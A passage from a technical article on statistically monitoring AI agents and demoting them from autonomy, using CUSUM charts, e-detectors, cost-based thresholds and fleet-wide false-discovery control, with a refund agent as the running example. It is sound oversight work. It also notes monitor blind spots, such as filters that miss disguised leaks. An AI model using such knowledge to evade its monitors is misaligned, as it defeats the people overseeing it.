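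The tolerance separates harmful changes from harmless ones. In one experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits received distorted images, with a tolerance of ten percentage points of error. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently triggered an alarm, though people can easily read shifted digits.

The method works when verdicts arrive late or in batches, and one version allows the error rate to drift. That version tests the average rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent rise in errors. To detect changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas start a new test at every task and raise an alarm when any test rejects, which gives an ARL0 of at least 1/δ. *E-detectors* shows that this older construction, due to Lorden, is an e-detector.

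For the refund agent, adding a tolerance of one percentage point to the trial's limit of 2.6% would require showing that the current error rate exceeds 3.6%. If the true rate is 6%, evidence that it exceeds 3.6% accumulates about a quarter as fast as evidence that it exceeds 2%. Larger declines in performance are easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows this for a related method, whose expected delay shrinks as the rise in expected loss grows. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses no fixed limit and covers changes between two unknown distributions of the same kind.

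### Ranking each case among earlier ones

Conformal test martingales don't require a baseline rate. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, like the wealth of someone placing fair bets. The method scores each new case by how strange it looks, such as by the gap between a prediction and the true value, then ranks that score among the earlier ones, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor who wagers that strange cases will become more common can't expect to profit.

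The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same cases is equally likely. This holds for independent cases with a constant error rate, but not when errors tend to cluster, because three errors in a row are then more likely than the same three errors spread over a month.

This approach suits graded scores better than a list of 0s and 1s. A common bet multiplies the wealth by up to 1.5 for the strangest cases and by as little as 0.5 for the most ordinary. On the refund agent's error stream, 98% of earlier entries are tied at 0, so correct refunds get random ranks. Even at a 6% error rate, betting on those ranks would shrink the wealth more than the errors would grow it. A bet that increases the wealth only on the most extreme 2% of ranks would avoid this loss, but that bet is the likelihood ratio again.

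Podkopaev and Ramdas object that conformal monitors raise an alarm for any change, harmful or not. In *WATCH* (2025), Prinster, Han and colleagues try to address this with two monitors. One tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and reweights the earlier cases to match. The main monitor then raises an alarm only if the results are still unusual after reweighting.

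Comparing the two monitors also gives a first indication of what caused an alarm. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the inputs look unchanged, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. If both monitors raise an alarm, the new inputs may be too unfamiliar for the reweighting to work. A shop could use the same comparison to help tell whether refund requests have become harder or its agent has become worse at handling them.

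Prinster and colleagues tested detection speed on three datasets, averaging 200 runs on each. WATCH was more than three times as fast as a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the same limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, with delays of 116 to 190 cases compared with 537 to 803. A monitor for demotion would normally limit ARL0 instead, and WATCH's advantage was much smaller under that limit. With an ARL0 of 20,000, the delays for WATCH and the older method were 102 and 111 cases on the first dataset, 156 and 154 on the second, and 143 and 193 on the third, so WATCH was clearly faster only on the third. It also needs much less computing time.

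The guarantee holds only if the reweighting is accurate. The first four versions of the paper also left out a necessary condition, that new cases may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample with just three observations. They state that the setting they tested satisfies the condition, so the experimental results remain valid.

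### Monitoring clinical notes by betting

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the bettor change the measurement during monitoring. Before each new text or image arrives, the bettor studies the earlier ones, guesses what has changed and picks a function whose value should be high if the guess is right. The return on the bet is the function's value for the new item minus its average over a calibration set, a fixed sample from before monitoring began. The bettor may use any past data except the calibration set to choose the function.

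The calibration set only approximates normal behaviour, so the ARL0 guarantee becomes exact only as the set grows infinitely large. But in the experiments, false alarms stayed within the target with calibration sets of just 30 items.

The researchers compared several kinds of bettor. One searched for changes in embeddings, which are numerical representations of text or images. Another used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose yes-or-no questions. A third, an ensemble, averaged the first two. The fixed monitors were conformal martingales with scores chosen beforehand.

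In a test on restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language-model bettor found the right question, about ambiance, and only a benchmark that knew the true change detected the shift faster. A fixed monitor aimed at ambiance was surprisingly slow because the text describing the change did not match well with how the change appeared in the embeddings. In tests on bird photographs where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, the ensemble detected the change fastest and the language-model bettor was second.

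The clinical data came from the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes that clinicians then edit. The researchers drew rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known model update. All the adaptive bettors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed monitors. The ensemble and the embedding bettor were fastest this time, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The language-model bettor was slower but gave more useful explanations, namely that clinicians less often had to restructure a note or delete irrelevant content after the update.

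That change was an improvement, and many of the rheumatologists said so. An alarm from this kind of monitor is a reason to look at the agent's work, but it would be a bad automatic trigger for demotion.

The success with 30 items doesn't carry over to rare errors either. The features that the researchers shifted in the reviews and photographs were present in 17% to 52% of items beforehand. A healthy refund agent has a 55% chance of making no errors in 30 refunds. If it makes none, the calibration average is zero, so a bettor who bets on errors loses nothing on a correct refund and profits from every error. With the largest stake the method allows, the bettor's wealth would reach $24,600 after about 650 refunds, even though the agent is healthy. The proof also assumes independent observations, so clusters of errors can cause false alarms here too.

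### Tests inside a single task

Some tools use the same mathematics to judge a single task while the agent is still working on it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores that a verifier, such as an AI judge, gives after each step. From a few hundred finished and labelled runs, it estimates how much more probable a series of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. It stops the run when this ratio passes a threshold, which is set so that no more than a chosen share of successful runs are stopped.

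On a set of multi-step research questions, with that share set at 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Applying the same 40% limit directly to the verifier's scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. On mathematics problems, early stopping kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the computation.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a single well-calibrated threshold on the verifier's score was competitive with E-valuator. On mathematics problems, E-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions, but the threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution.

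For these tools, a false alarm means stopping a task that would have succeeded. If the shop allowed this for 5% of successful refunds, the tools could stop about five good refunds from a healthy agent every day, and none of those alarms would be evidence of a decline. The shop could record the daily share of stopped tasks as a separate stream, with the same cautions that apply to any noisy judge. Both tools assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. A change in the agent can break that assumption, and neither tool checks for this.

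## Choosing the threshold: slow detection against false demotions

Every monitor described so far raises an alarm when a count, an average or a total reaches a limit that someone has to choose. With a low limit the shop keeps demoting healthy agents, and with a high one a degraded agent works alone for longer. Shewhart, in a 1931 passage that Baudin (2024) quotes, describes the choice as a balance between the cost of looking for trouble that doesn't exist and the harm of overlooking trouble that does.

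For the refund agent's CUSUM chart, the first-order formulas give these values:

| Threshold h | Refunds between false demotions (ARL0) | Days between false demotions | Detection delay in refunds | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 850 | 9 | 77 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2,600 | 26 | 113 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 7,500 | 75 | 150 | 6.0 |

The extra errors are those beyond what a healthy agent would have made in the same time. The formulas ignore overshoot, so the true rate of false demotions is about a third lower than the rate in the table.

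Doubling the time between false demotions adds about ln(2)/0.0267, or 26 refunds, to the detection delay, and increasing it tenfold adds about 86. A degraded agent makes about one extra error in 26 refunds, so the shop can halve its false demotions by accepting about one more wrong refund each time the agent declines. Halme and Koivunen (2026) checked this logarithmic relationship by simulation in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. Their plot of CUSUM's delay against the logarithm of ARL0 was a straight line with the slope that the theory predicts.

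Doubling ARL0 delays detection less when each observation provides more information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point in a text at which a language model starts making things up, and estimates the information at 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word). That is 130 times as much as one refund provides, so doubling ARL0 adds a fifth of a token to the delay. If the refund agent's error rate rose only from 2% to 3%, the same doubling would add about 310 refunds.

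Large declines take few observations to detect. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) simulates a tool whose warning signals become more frequent when it degrades. When their frequency rose from 2% to 30%, detection took five observations on average. But each run started with even odds that the tool had already degraded, and the test measured detection speed but not false alarms.

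Some organisations prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a package for monitoring hospitals, and its example allows each hospital a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. For the refund agent, with 36,500 refunds a year, the same limit would require an ARL0 of about 710,000 and a threshold of 9.5. Detection would then take about 318 refunds, with 13 extra errors in that time. By default, the package sets its threshold by simulating 200 hospitals. With a 5% limit, only about ten of these cross the threshold, so a shop that copies the method should run many more simulations.

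### Putting a price on both mistakes

A shop that can estimate its costs doesn't have to pick an ARL0 by feel. It needs six numbers:

- F, the cost of a false demotion
- L, the loss from one error
- c, the chance that the agent degrades at any given refund
- d, the rise in the error rate when it does, here 0.04
- a, the information per task while the agent is healthy, 0.0189 (the average fall in the total)
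- b, the information per task once it has degraded, 0.0267

False demotions cost F/ARL0 per refund, which is roughly F·a·e^(−h). Late detection costs c·d·L for every refund of delay, and the delay is roughly h/b. The total cost per refund is therefore about

F·a·e^(−h) + c·d·L·h/b.

As h rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The sum is lowest where a small increase in h saves exactly as much as it costs, which happens when F·a·e^(−h) = c·d·L/b. Solving for h gives

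h = ln(F·a·b / (c·d·L)).

Suppose an approval costs $3 and a wrong refund costs $100. Autonomy is then cheaper than approval at a 2% error rate, where errors cost an average of $2 per refund, but not at 6%, where they cost $6. A falsely demoted agent needs about 140 approved refunds to pass the sequential test and return to autonomous mode, so F is 140 × $3, or $420. If the agent degrades on average once every 10,000 refunds, or 100 days, the formula gives ln(530), or about 6.3.

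| Threshold h | Cost of false demotions per day | Cost of late detection per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $16.00 | $4.50 | $20.50 |
| 5 | $5.60 | $6.00 | $11.60 |
| 6.3 | $1.50 | $7.90 | $9.40 |
| 7 | $0.70 | $9.00 | $9.70 |
| 8 | $0.30 | $10.50 | $10.80 |

Allowing for overshoot lowers the best threshold by about 0.4, to 5.9. That is almost the same as 5.8, the threshold at which the CUSUM chart gave as few false alarms as a daily limit of seven errors.

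The total hardly changes between 6 and 7, although ARL0 almost triples. Simpson and Keats (1994), in *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model*, recommend exploiting this. They first find the cheapest CUSUM design, then look nearby for one that costs slightly more and performs much better. In an example from a foundry, the cheapest design had an ARL0 of 394 samples and a delay of 7.0. Another, costing 1.3% more, had an ARL0 of 736 and a delay of 4.7. (The designs could also differ in the size and timing of samples, which is how both figures improved at once.)

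A difference of 1.3% is smaller than the likely error in their cost model, which uses a standard 1986 formula that takes only the two average run lengths as inputs. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, showed that this formula is wrong for charts that carry evidence over from one sample to the next. They compared it with simulated costs for EWMA charts in 36 scenarios and found discrepancies of up to 20%, generally larger for charts with longer memories.

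The formula for h is a similar simplification because it assumes that the total is at zero when the agent degrades. It is good enough for a first choice, but an organization with a lot of money at stake should simulate the whole cycle of healthy work, decline, alarm and repair, and add up the costs. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi found that 10,000 simulated cycles gave accurate results.

### Which inputs matter most

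Because h depends on the logarithm of its inputs, mistakes in them have a reduced effect on it. If the shop misjudges one of the costs by a factor of two, h changes by 0.7, and a factor of ten changes it by 2.3, which still changes the frequency of false demotions about tenfold.

The chance of a shift, c, is usually the hardest input to estimate. *Control charts*, a study of cost-optimal charts for processes with random shifts, takes the frequency and size of shifts from historical data, but a new agent has little history. If the shop has seen three declines in 300 days, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in that period is 0.6 to 8.8, and the best threshold could be anywhere from 5.2 to 7.9. If most declines follow software updates, c also varies over time, and the shop can give the chart a head start after each update.

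Underestimating how often shifts occur costs more in this example than overestimating it. If the shop assumes one shift per 10,000 refunds when the true rate is one per 1,000, it sets h at about 6.3 and pays $81 a day instead of $61. If it assumes one per 1,000 when the true rate is one per 10,000, it sets h at about 4 and pays $21 a day instead of $9.40. With these costs, a shop that finds both rates equally plausible should lean towards the lower threshold.

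The $420 for a false demotion is also debatable. While people approve a healthy agent's refunds, they catch the 2% that are wrong, which saves $2 per refund. If the shop counts that saving, F drops to $140 and h to 5.2. If it leaves out the saving but adds $1,000 of an engineer's time for each alarm, F rises to $1,420 and h to 7.5.

Some costs are hard to include in the formula. Simpson and Keats discuss objections that William Woodall raised in 1986, including that the cheapest design may permit too many false alarms and that it ignores how people's efforts affect costs. Their soft-drink bottle example supports the first objection. In one scenario, the cheapest chart raised a false alarm every 17 samples on average, and doubling that interval increased the cost by only 0.9%.

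Baudin is concerned with the ratio of true to false alarms, since staff stop believing a monitor that is usually wrong. If the refund agent degrades once in 10,000 refunds, a chart with h = 4 raises almost four false alarms for each true one. A chart with h = 6.3 raises only about one false alarm for every three true ones. A shop that has to ask people to take over an agent's work when an alarm sounds has a good reason to prefer h = 6.3, even if a cost estimate favours h = 4.

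Poor verdicts also change the best threshold. With the AI judge that Dubey measured, both a and b fall by a factor of about seven to nine, and the formula gives h = 2.2. The shop would then have a false demotion every three weeks and a delay of about 430 refunds, at nearly four times the total cost with perfect verdicts. Better checking would therefore be worth roughly the difference, about $28 a day.

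The formula also gives the same weight to every refund handled between the shift and the alarm. That is wrong if errors compound, as when an agent writes wrong entries into a customer database and later relies on them. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Vincent Poor for harm that grows by a constant factor with each observation. In that case, the monitor with the best worst-case performance is a CUSUM with the logarithm of that factor added to every score. If each refund during the delay did 1% more harm than the one before, the refund agent would need 35 correct refunds to cancel an error instead of 26. If the growth were about 1.9% per refund, a healthy agent's total would no longer tend to fall, so the chart could not keep false demotions rare without becoming very slow to detect a real shift.

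### When one error is enough

If a wrong refund costs $2,000 instead of $100 and nothing else changes, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.3. Above roughly $17,700 per error, the threshold falls below 1.10, the score for a single error, so the shop should demote the agent at its first error.

That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula's approximations are poor at low thresholds. We can instead compare the two strictest rules directly. The strictest demotes the agent at its first error. The next, a CUSUM with a threshold just above 1.10, demotes it when a second error comes within 27 refunds of the first. If we use the exact waiting times for both rules, demotion at the first error is cheaper only when an error costs more than about $72,000.

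Neither figure has much practical use for ordinary refunds. A healthy agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, so once an error costs more than $150, having a person approve every refund is cheaper than letting even a healthy agent work alone. At $2,000 per error, the agent's mistakes would cost an average of $40 per refund. The formula helps choose among thresholds, but it assumes that the agent should have autonomy.

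A one-strike rule makes much more sense for errors that a healthy agent hardly ever makes. Suppose a healthy agent sends one customer's card details to another once in 10,000 refunds, and a degraded agent does so three times in 10,000. With the same values of F and c, demoting the agent at the first leak is the cheapest rule once a leak costs more than about $360. Autonomy still saves money until a leak costs $30,000, so between those amounts the shop should let the agent work alone and demote it at the first leak. This rule would demote a healthy agent about once every 100 days.

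The two limits move in opposite directions as the error becomes more common, and with these costs they meet at a baseline rate of about one error in 1,100 tasks. If the error is more common than that and its rate triples when the agent degrades, a one-strike rule is never the cheapest choice, because it costs less either to wait for more evidence or not to grant autonomy at all.

A single error can also set off the chart if a degraded agent is much more likely to make it than a healthy one. If a degraded agent would leak card details 100 times as often, one leak scores ln(100), or 4.6, which is enough to set off any chart with a threshold of 4.6 or less. An error that a degraded agent would make three times as often scores only ln(3), or 1.10, however rare it is.

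### Errors too rare to count

A one-strike rule limits the number of leaks but can't prevent the first, because a monitor that counts errors can't raise an alarm before an error has happened.

Accumulating evidence is too slow for leaks of customer details. For a rise from one to three leaks in 10,000 refunds, the information per task is about 0.00013, roughly 200 times less than for ordinary errors. A CUSUM with h = 4 would take about 23,000 refunds, or nearly eight months, to detect the rise, and by then the agent would have leaked the details of about seven customers. The first-error rule demotes the agent after one leak, which takes 33 days on average at the higher rate.

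Testing the agent beforehand doesn't solve the problem. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 10,000 refunds without a leak to show that the rate is below three in 10,000. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this obstacle in a study of how models respond to a failure that happens once in 10,000 trials. Waiting for such failures took more computation than the local hardware could provide, so the experimenters planted one in each run and gave the model a note describing the long series of successes before it. Planting a failure shows how a system behaves when something goes wrong, but not how often failures will occur.

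Protection against rare severe harm has to work the first time the agent attempts a harmful action. Samani and Atkeson's remedy is an independent mechanism that blocks the action, whatever the agent's error rate. Where no reliable block exists, the shop can keep human approval for the few actions that could cause such harm and let the agent take the rest on its own.

Blocked attempts can also be used to detect a shift. Suppose a filter stops any message that contains another customer's card number, and a healthy agent triggers it three times in 1,000 refunds. If that rate triples when the agent degrades, a CUSUM with h = 4 detects the rise after about 770 refunds, or just under eight days, and none of these blocked attempts harms a customer. This method assumes that blocked attempts and real leaks rise together, but an agent might get worse only at disguised leaks that the filter misses.

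### Two hundred agents

A company that runs 200 refund agents handles 20,000 refunds a day. If each agent has its own chart with h = 4, about eight healthy agents lose their autonomy every day. At 140 approvals per demotion, staff would have to check roughly 1,100 extra refunds a day.

If the costs per agent are the same, the best threshold is the same for the company with 200 agents as for a shop with one, because false demotions and real declines both increase 200-fold. At h = 6.3, the company would see about two real declines and 0.7 false demotions a day, which may be manageable.

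A higher threshold is justified when demotions cost the company more across the fleet than the sum of their costs for each agent considered alone. If the company has only ten reviewers, the fifth demotion in a day does more harm than the first because refunds begin to queue. If an alarm about any agent leads the company to suspend them all, a false alarm costs far more than $420. To keep false demotions across the whole fleet as rare as they are for one agent at h = 4, the company would need a threshold of about 9.2, which would raise the detection delay for each agent from 113 refunds to about 307.

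A joint threshold controls the chance of at least one false alarm across a group of charts. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) sets one for the attribute reliability monitor, a system designed to help satellites identify which outputs of an AI model are reliable. The model estimates how much of a thermal image shows each of six attributes, such as water, clouds and land. The monitor prompts the model for these estimates in six different wordings and measures how much the answers disagree. Each attribute has its own CUSUM of this disagreement. When an attribute's CUSUM reaches the threshold, the system stops using that attribute and keeps the others.

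Mousist set its threshold by simulating 2,000 monitoring runs from the model's answers to undamaged images. It recorded the largest total that any of the six charts reached in each run, then chose the threshold that only 5% of runs exceeded, about 14.5. (This is measured in standard deviations of disagreement, so it isn't comparable with the refund agent's h.) The simulation drew whole scenes at a time, which preserved the correlations between attributes. A company could do the same with a fleet's records by drawing whole days, so that agents with a shared fault still fail together in the simulation.

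Mousist then tested the monitor on images with steadily worsening damage. When the damage was striping, the monitor suspended three attributes, and the model's estimates of all three had become less accurate. The average error for ice and snow, for example, had risen from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points. The monitor missed a smaller increase in the error for clouds, from 12.8 to 15.0. When the damage was blur, the monitor suspended five attributes. The estimates of four had become less accurate, but the error for ice and snow had fallen slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5.

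This is a useful demonstration of demoting one ability at a time, but it is weak evidence of how often the monitor would be wrong in use. The 135 test images overlapped and came from only 15 scenes. The 5% limit applies to a run of 675 monitored images, so the chance of a false alarm would keep growing over a longer mission. Because the monitor measures disagreement, it can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer to all six prompts.

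### Limiting the share of false demotions

A company with hundreds of agents may care less about avoiding every false demotion than about limiting the share of demotions that are false. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate. If it is 10%, nine in ten demotions are justified on average.

Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, developed a method that keeps the false discovery rate for a group of CUSUM charts below a chosen limit at each point in time. The guarantee covers reports at times fixed in advance, such as every Friday. A company that demotes an agent as soon as an alarm goes off loses this guarantee because the data determine when it acts, as they do for the manager who tests every day and acts on the first significant result.

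In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) simulated 100 healthy streams for 400 observations and stopped at the first alarm. With a 5% limit, Gandy and Lau's method made a false report in 91% of runs. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove that no monitor with a finite ARL0 can avoid the problem entirely, because if every agent is healthy, the first alarm will eventually come and everything it reports will be false.

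Their solution allows the false discovery rate to grow with the time spent monitoring. A company first chooses a limit q for the false discovery rate and a period B, and sets α = q/B. It gives each of its K agents an e-detector, the running wealth of someone who bets a fresh dollar against the agent at every refund. It then ranks the agents by wealth and demotes the top r, where r is the largest number for which the agent in r-th place has at least

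K / (α × r).

For 200 agents, a limit of 10% and a period of 30 days (3,000 refunds per agent), α is 0.1/3,000. The company demotes an agent that declines alone once the wealth against it reaches $6 million. If 20 agents decline together, the threshold for each is $300,000, which each reaches about 112 refunds sooner. The guarantee holds whenever the company acts within the 30 days. It also holds when the agents' errors are related, provided that each bet remains fair to someone who can see all the agents' records.

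In another simulation with 100 streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared this joint rule with separate charts that did not adjust for the number of streams. When nothing had changed, the separate charts raised at least one false alarm in 97% of runs and the joint rule in 3%. The joint rule was slower, taking 85 observations to identify eight of ten changed streams, compared with 61 for the separate charts, and 77 to identify 40 of 50, compared with 68. A fixed higher threshold for every stream, which also raised false alarms in 3% of runs, took 104 observations in the first case and 112 in the second.

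Agents in a fleet often share a model, so one bad update can degrade all of them at once. A single CUSUM on the combined error stream would detect this sooner than each agent's own chart. Even with a threshold of 9.2, it would raise the alarm after about 307 refunds, which 200 agents complete in the first ten minutes of a ten-hour day. But if only one agent degrades, the combined error rate rises from 2% to 2.02%, which that chart can barely detect. The company therefore needs a combined chart to detect shared faults and a chart for each agent to detect individual ones.

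## What to do after an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the agent's error rate has risen, but it doesn't reveal the cause, and some alarms are false. With the threshold of 6.3 from the cost example, about one alarm in four is false. The first response should therefore be quick and easy to reverse. A sensible order is:

1. Limit what the agent can do.
2. Stop or recheck work it has already started.
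3. Find the cause.
4. Repair it.
5. Test whether the agent is fit to work alone again.
6. Restart the chart, with a new baseline if the old one no longer applies.

The limit comes before diagnosis because diagnosis can be slow. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers took more than a week to find and confirm one of the three faults behind the complaints of spring 2026. In a week, a degraded refund agent makes about 28 more errors than a healthy one.

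### Limiting the agent and its unfinished work

A demotion works only if someone can take over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines each level of autonomy partly by who or what takes over when the agent can't continue. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a system that replaces an agent's reasoning with faster scripts. Before a script goes live, the system checks that the version it would fall back on still runs. The shop can do the same by making sure, before any alarm, that it has enough trained staff to approve 100 refunds a day.

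The limit should also be enforced outside the agent. In AWS's design, a policy engine between the agent and its tools blocks any call not allowed at the agent's current level, so a demotion doesn't depend on the agent complying.

Actions already in a queue when an agent is demoted need a separate check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* numbers each version of an agent's authority. Suppose the system authorises a trade under version 41, and the agent's trading limit falls before the trade leaves the queue. The current version is now 42, so the component that submits trades rejects the trade. The tests used a simulated broker. A shop can get much the same protection if its payment system checks the agent's current level immediately before it pays.

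If the shop audits only a sample, it should also recheck refunds the agent has already paid. The CUSUM chart gives a rough starting point, because the decline most likely began just after the total was last zero. In the earlier example, the alarm came at refund 93 and the total was last zero at refund 59, so the recheck would start at refund 60.

### Full demotion or a narrower limit

The shop often doesn't need people to approve every refund. Suppose again that an approval costs $3 and a wrong refund costs $100 on average, and that the 60 largest refunds each day account for 85% of the losses. The shop could lower the agent's spending limit so that people approve only those 60.

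If the agent has degraded, lowering the limit costs $180 a day and prevents $510 of losses, a net gain of $330. Requiring approval for all 100 refunds gains $300. If the alarm was false, the lower limit wastes $10 a day and full approval wastes $100. With these figures, lowering the limit is better in both cases, though the result depends on losses being concentrated in large refunds and on approvers catching every error.

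The shop can also demote the agent for only one type of task. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, lowers an agent's level only for the category of incident in which its failure rate passed a limit. This suits a fault in one tool or policy. However, a chart for a category with a tenth of the refunds takes ten times as many days to collect the same evidence, so the shop still needs a chart for all refunds together.

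The shop can also easily blame the wrong category. If ten errors fall at random among ten equally common types of refund, there is about a one in eight chance that some type will have four or more of them. The shop should check that the pattern holds in new refunds before it returns the other types to the agent.

Factories have used a graded scheme since 1943, when Harold Dodge published the first continuous sampling plan. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes how it works. Inspectors check every item until they have seen i good ones in a row, then check only a fraction f at random. As soon as they find a defect, they return to checking everything. The average share of items they check is

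f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i),

where p is the defect rate. With i = 49 and f = 5%, the shop would check about 12% of a healthy refund agent's work and 52% of a degraded agent's. If checkers correct every error they find, 1.8% of refunds go out wrong in the first case and 2.9% in the second. The worst possible average, at any constant error rate, is about 3.0%.

This plan limits the harm without requiring a decision about whether the agent has degraded. But a single defect triggers full inspection, so factories have to keep changing how much they inspect. Later versions react more gradually. One returns to full inspection only if a second defect follows soon after the first. Another starts by raising the sampling rate and moves to full inspection only after further defects.

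### A warning that triggers extra checks

A CUSUM chart can use the same idea. Suppose the shop audits a random 5% of refunds and plots the verdicts with an alarm threshold of 5.8. It also sets a warning threshold at the lowest useful level, which a single error is enough to reach. After a warning, the shop checks every refund until the chart's total either falls back to zero or reaches the alarm threshold.

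The extra checks don't make the chart less reliable. The shop decides to check more because of past verdicts, and a healthy agent still has a 2% chance of error on each new refund. The average number of checked refunds between false alarms therefore stays the same. The approximate effect on cost and speed is:

| Auditing rule | Share checked while healthy | Days to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
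| 5% at all times | 5% | 38 |
| 10% at all times | 10% | 19 |
| 5%, rising to 100% after a warning | 10% | 7 |
| Every refund | 100% | 2 |

The warning cuts the delay by almost two thirds compared with a constant 10% audit, with about the same amount of checking. A healthy agent triggers a warning about once every 1,000 refunds, and each warning leads to full checking for about 58 refunds. If the agent has degraded, most of the remaining delay comes from waiting for an audit to find the first error. A shop that already checks every refund can use a warning to postpone software updates or start the diagnosis early.

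### Published demotion rules

Most published schemes describe what happens after a demotion in more detail than how often a demotion will be a false alarm. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja demote a skill when people correct it too often or when its inputs look too unfamiliar. Promotion requires both good results and a person's recorded authorisation. They let the user set the correction limit and the length of the window, which together determine the false-alarm rate.

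AWS combines five measures into a score from 0 to 100 over the latest 50 actions. To enter a level, an agent must score at least five points above the bottom of that level's range, and it stays until its score falls below the bottom. Using different thresholds for moving up and down, called hysteresis, stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth.

The combined score would be a poor detector for the refund agent. Accuracy has a weight of 25%. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly, a rise in errors from 2% to 6% lowers the score by only one point. If the other four measures stayed perfect, the agent would lose the top level only after 19 errors in 50 actions.

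AWS also demotes an agent immediately when its safety measure falls below a floor, regardless of its other measures. The safety measure can be no higher than 100 minus the percentage of proposed actions that people reject, so a 30% rejection rate caps it at 70. AWS doesn't specify the floor. With a floor of 95, the third rejection in 50 proposals would trigger a demotion. The 4% window rule has the same threshold, and it demotes a healthy refund agent about every 340 refunds. With a floor of 90, a demotion would take six rejections in 50, and a healthy agent would go more than 20,000 refunds between demotions. At the top level, though, people only audit actions afterwards, so there may be few proposals to reject.

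A simpler, widely used rule is the one in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier checks each action so that the user doesn't have to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the product returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is a reasonable way to stop an agent that can't make progress, but it would be a bad test for a decline because allowed actions never reduce the session total. If the classifier blocks 1% of actions, an agent whose error rate hasn't changed will still reach 20 blocks after about 2,000 actions.

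In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) propose evidence gates, which are measured conditions that a coding agent must meet for each level and type of task. The agent loses the level if a metric later passes its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. One metric is the share of code-editing episodes that end with no check after the last edit. In 45 sessions from one developer, they estimated this share at 23.4%, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. A demotion threshold of 30% would lie inside that interval, so it might demote an agent whose true share had not changed. Their prototype measures how often checks are missing but does not enforce the gates.

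### Fast demotion and slow promotion

Nearly all these schemes make it easier to lose autonomy than to gain it. In *HAIF*, any team member can demote an AI system without formal approval, while promotion to the top level takes at least eight review cycles. The framework's reason is that teams tend to delegate too much too early. A second, practical reason is that the shop can cancel an unnecessary demotion the next day but may never recover money the agent has sent to the wrong person.

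The argument is weaker when demotions are often false, because slow promotion makes each false demotion last longer. The next table shows the share of time a healthy agent would spend in approval mode under the 4% window rule and under the daily limit of seven errors. Requalification takes 140 refunds, as in the sequential test. In the last column, the agent also waits a week for a manager's authorisation.

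| Refunds between false demotions | Time in approval mode | With a week's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 29% | 71% |
| 24,600 | 0.6% | 3.3% |

Hysteresis prevents rapid switching by keeping the agent demoted for longer, but it doesn't delay the first false demotion. Long minimum periods are also expensive. If a HAIF cycle were one day, eight cycles would require 800 approvals and cost $2,400, compared with $420 for the sequential test.

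Human approval may also protect the shop less than it expects. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

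For the refund agent, full approval costs $3 per refund and could prevent at most $6 of losses per refund at a 6% error rate, so it pays for itself only if approvers catch at least half the errors. If they catch only 13.6%, it would prevent just $0.82 of losses per refund. In that case, the shop should pause the agent, narrow its permissions or improve the automatic checks.

Fast demotion is still right for errors that are too serious to repeat, and for any response that does little harm if it is mistaken. Full demotion should require a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Promotion should take as long as the evidence requires, but the shop should set a deadline so that no agent stays in approval mode by default. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2015), the standard for continuous sampling in factories, includes provisions for full inspection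 that goes on too long and for inspectors who miss defects.

### Finding the cause

Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of drift that need different responses. If the agent has got worse, they return to an earlier version and review more of its work. If the expert whom the agent imitates has changed methods, the agent needs new examples. If the marking criteria have changed, they revise the criteria and recalculate the old scores. A refund shop should also consider a change in its requests. It can test the main possibilities separately:

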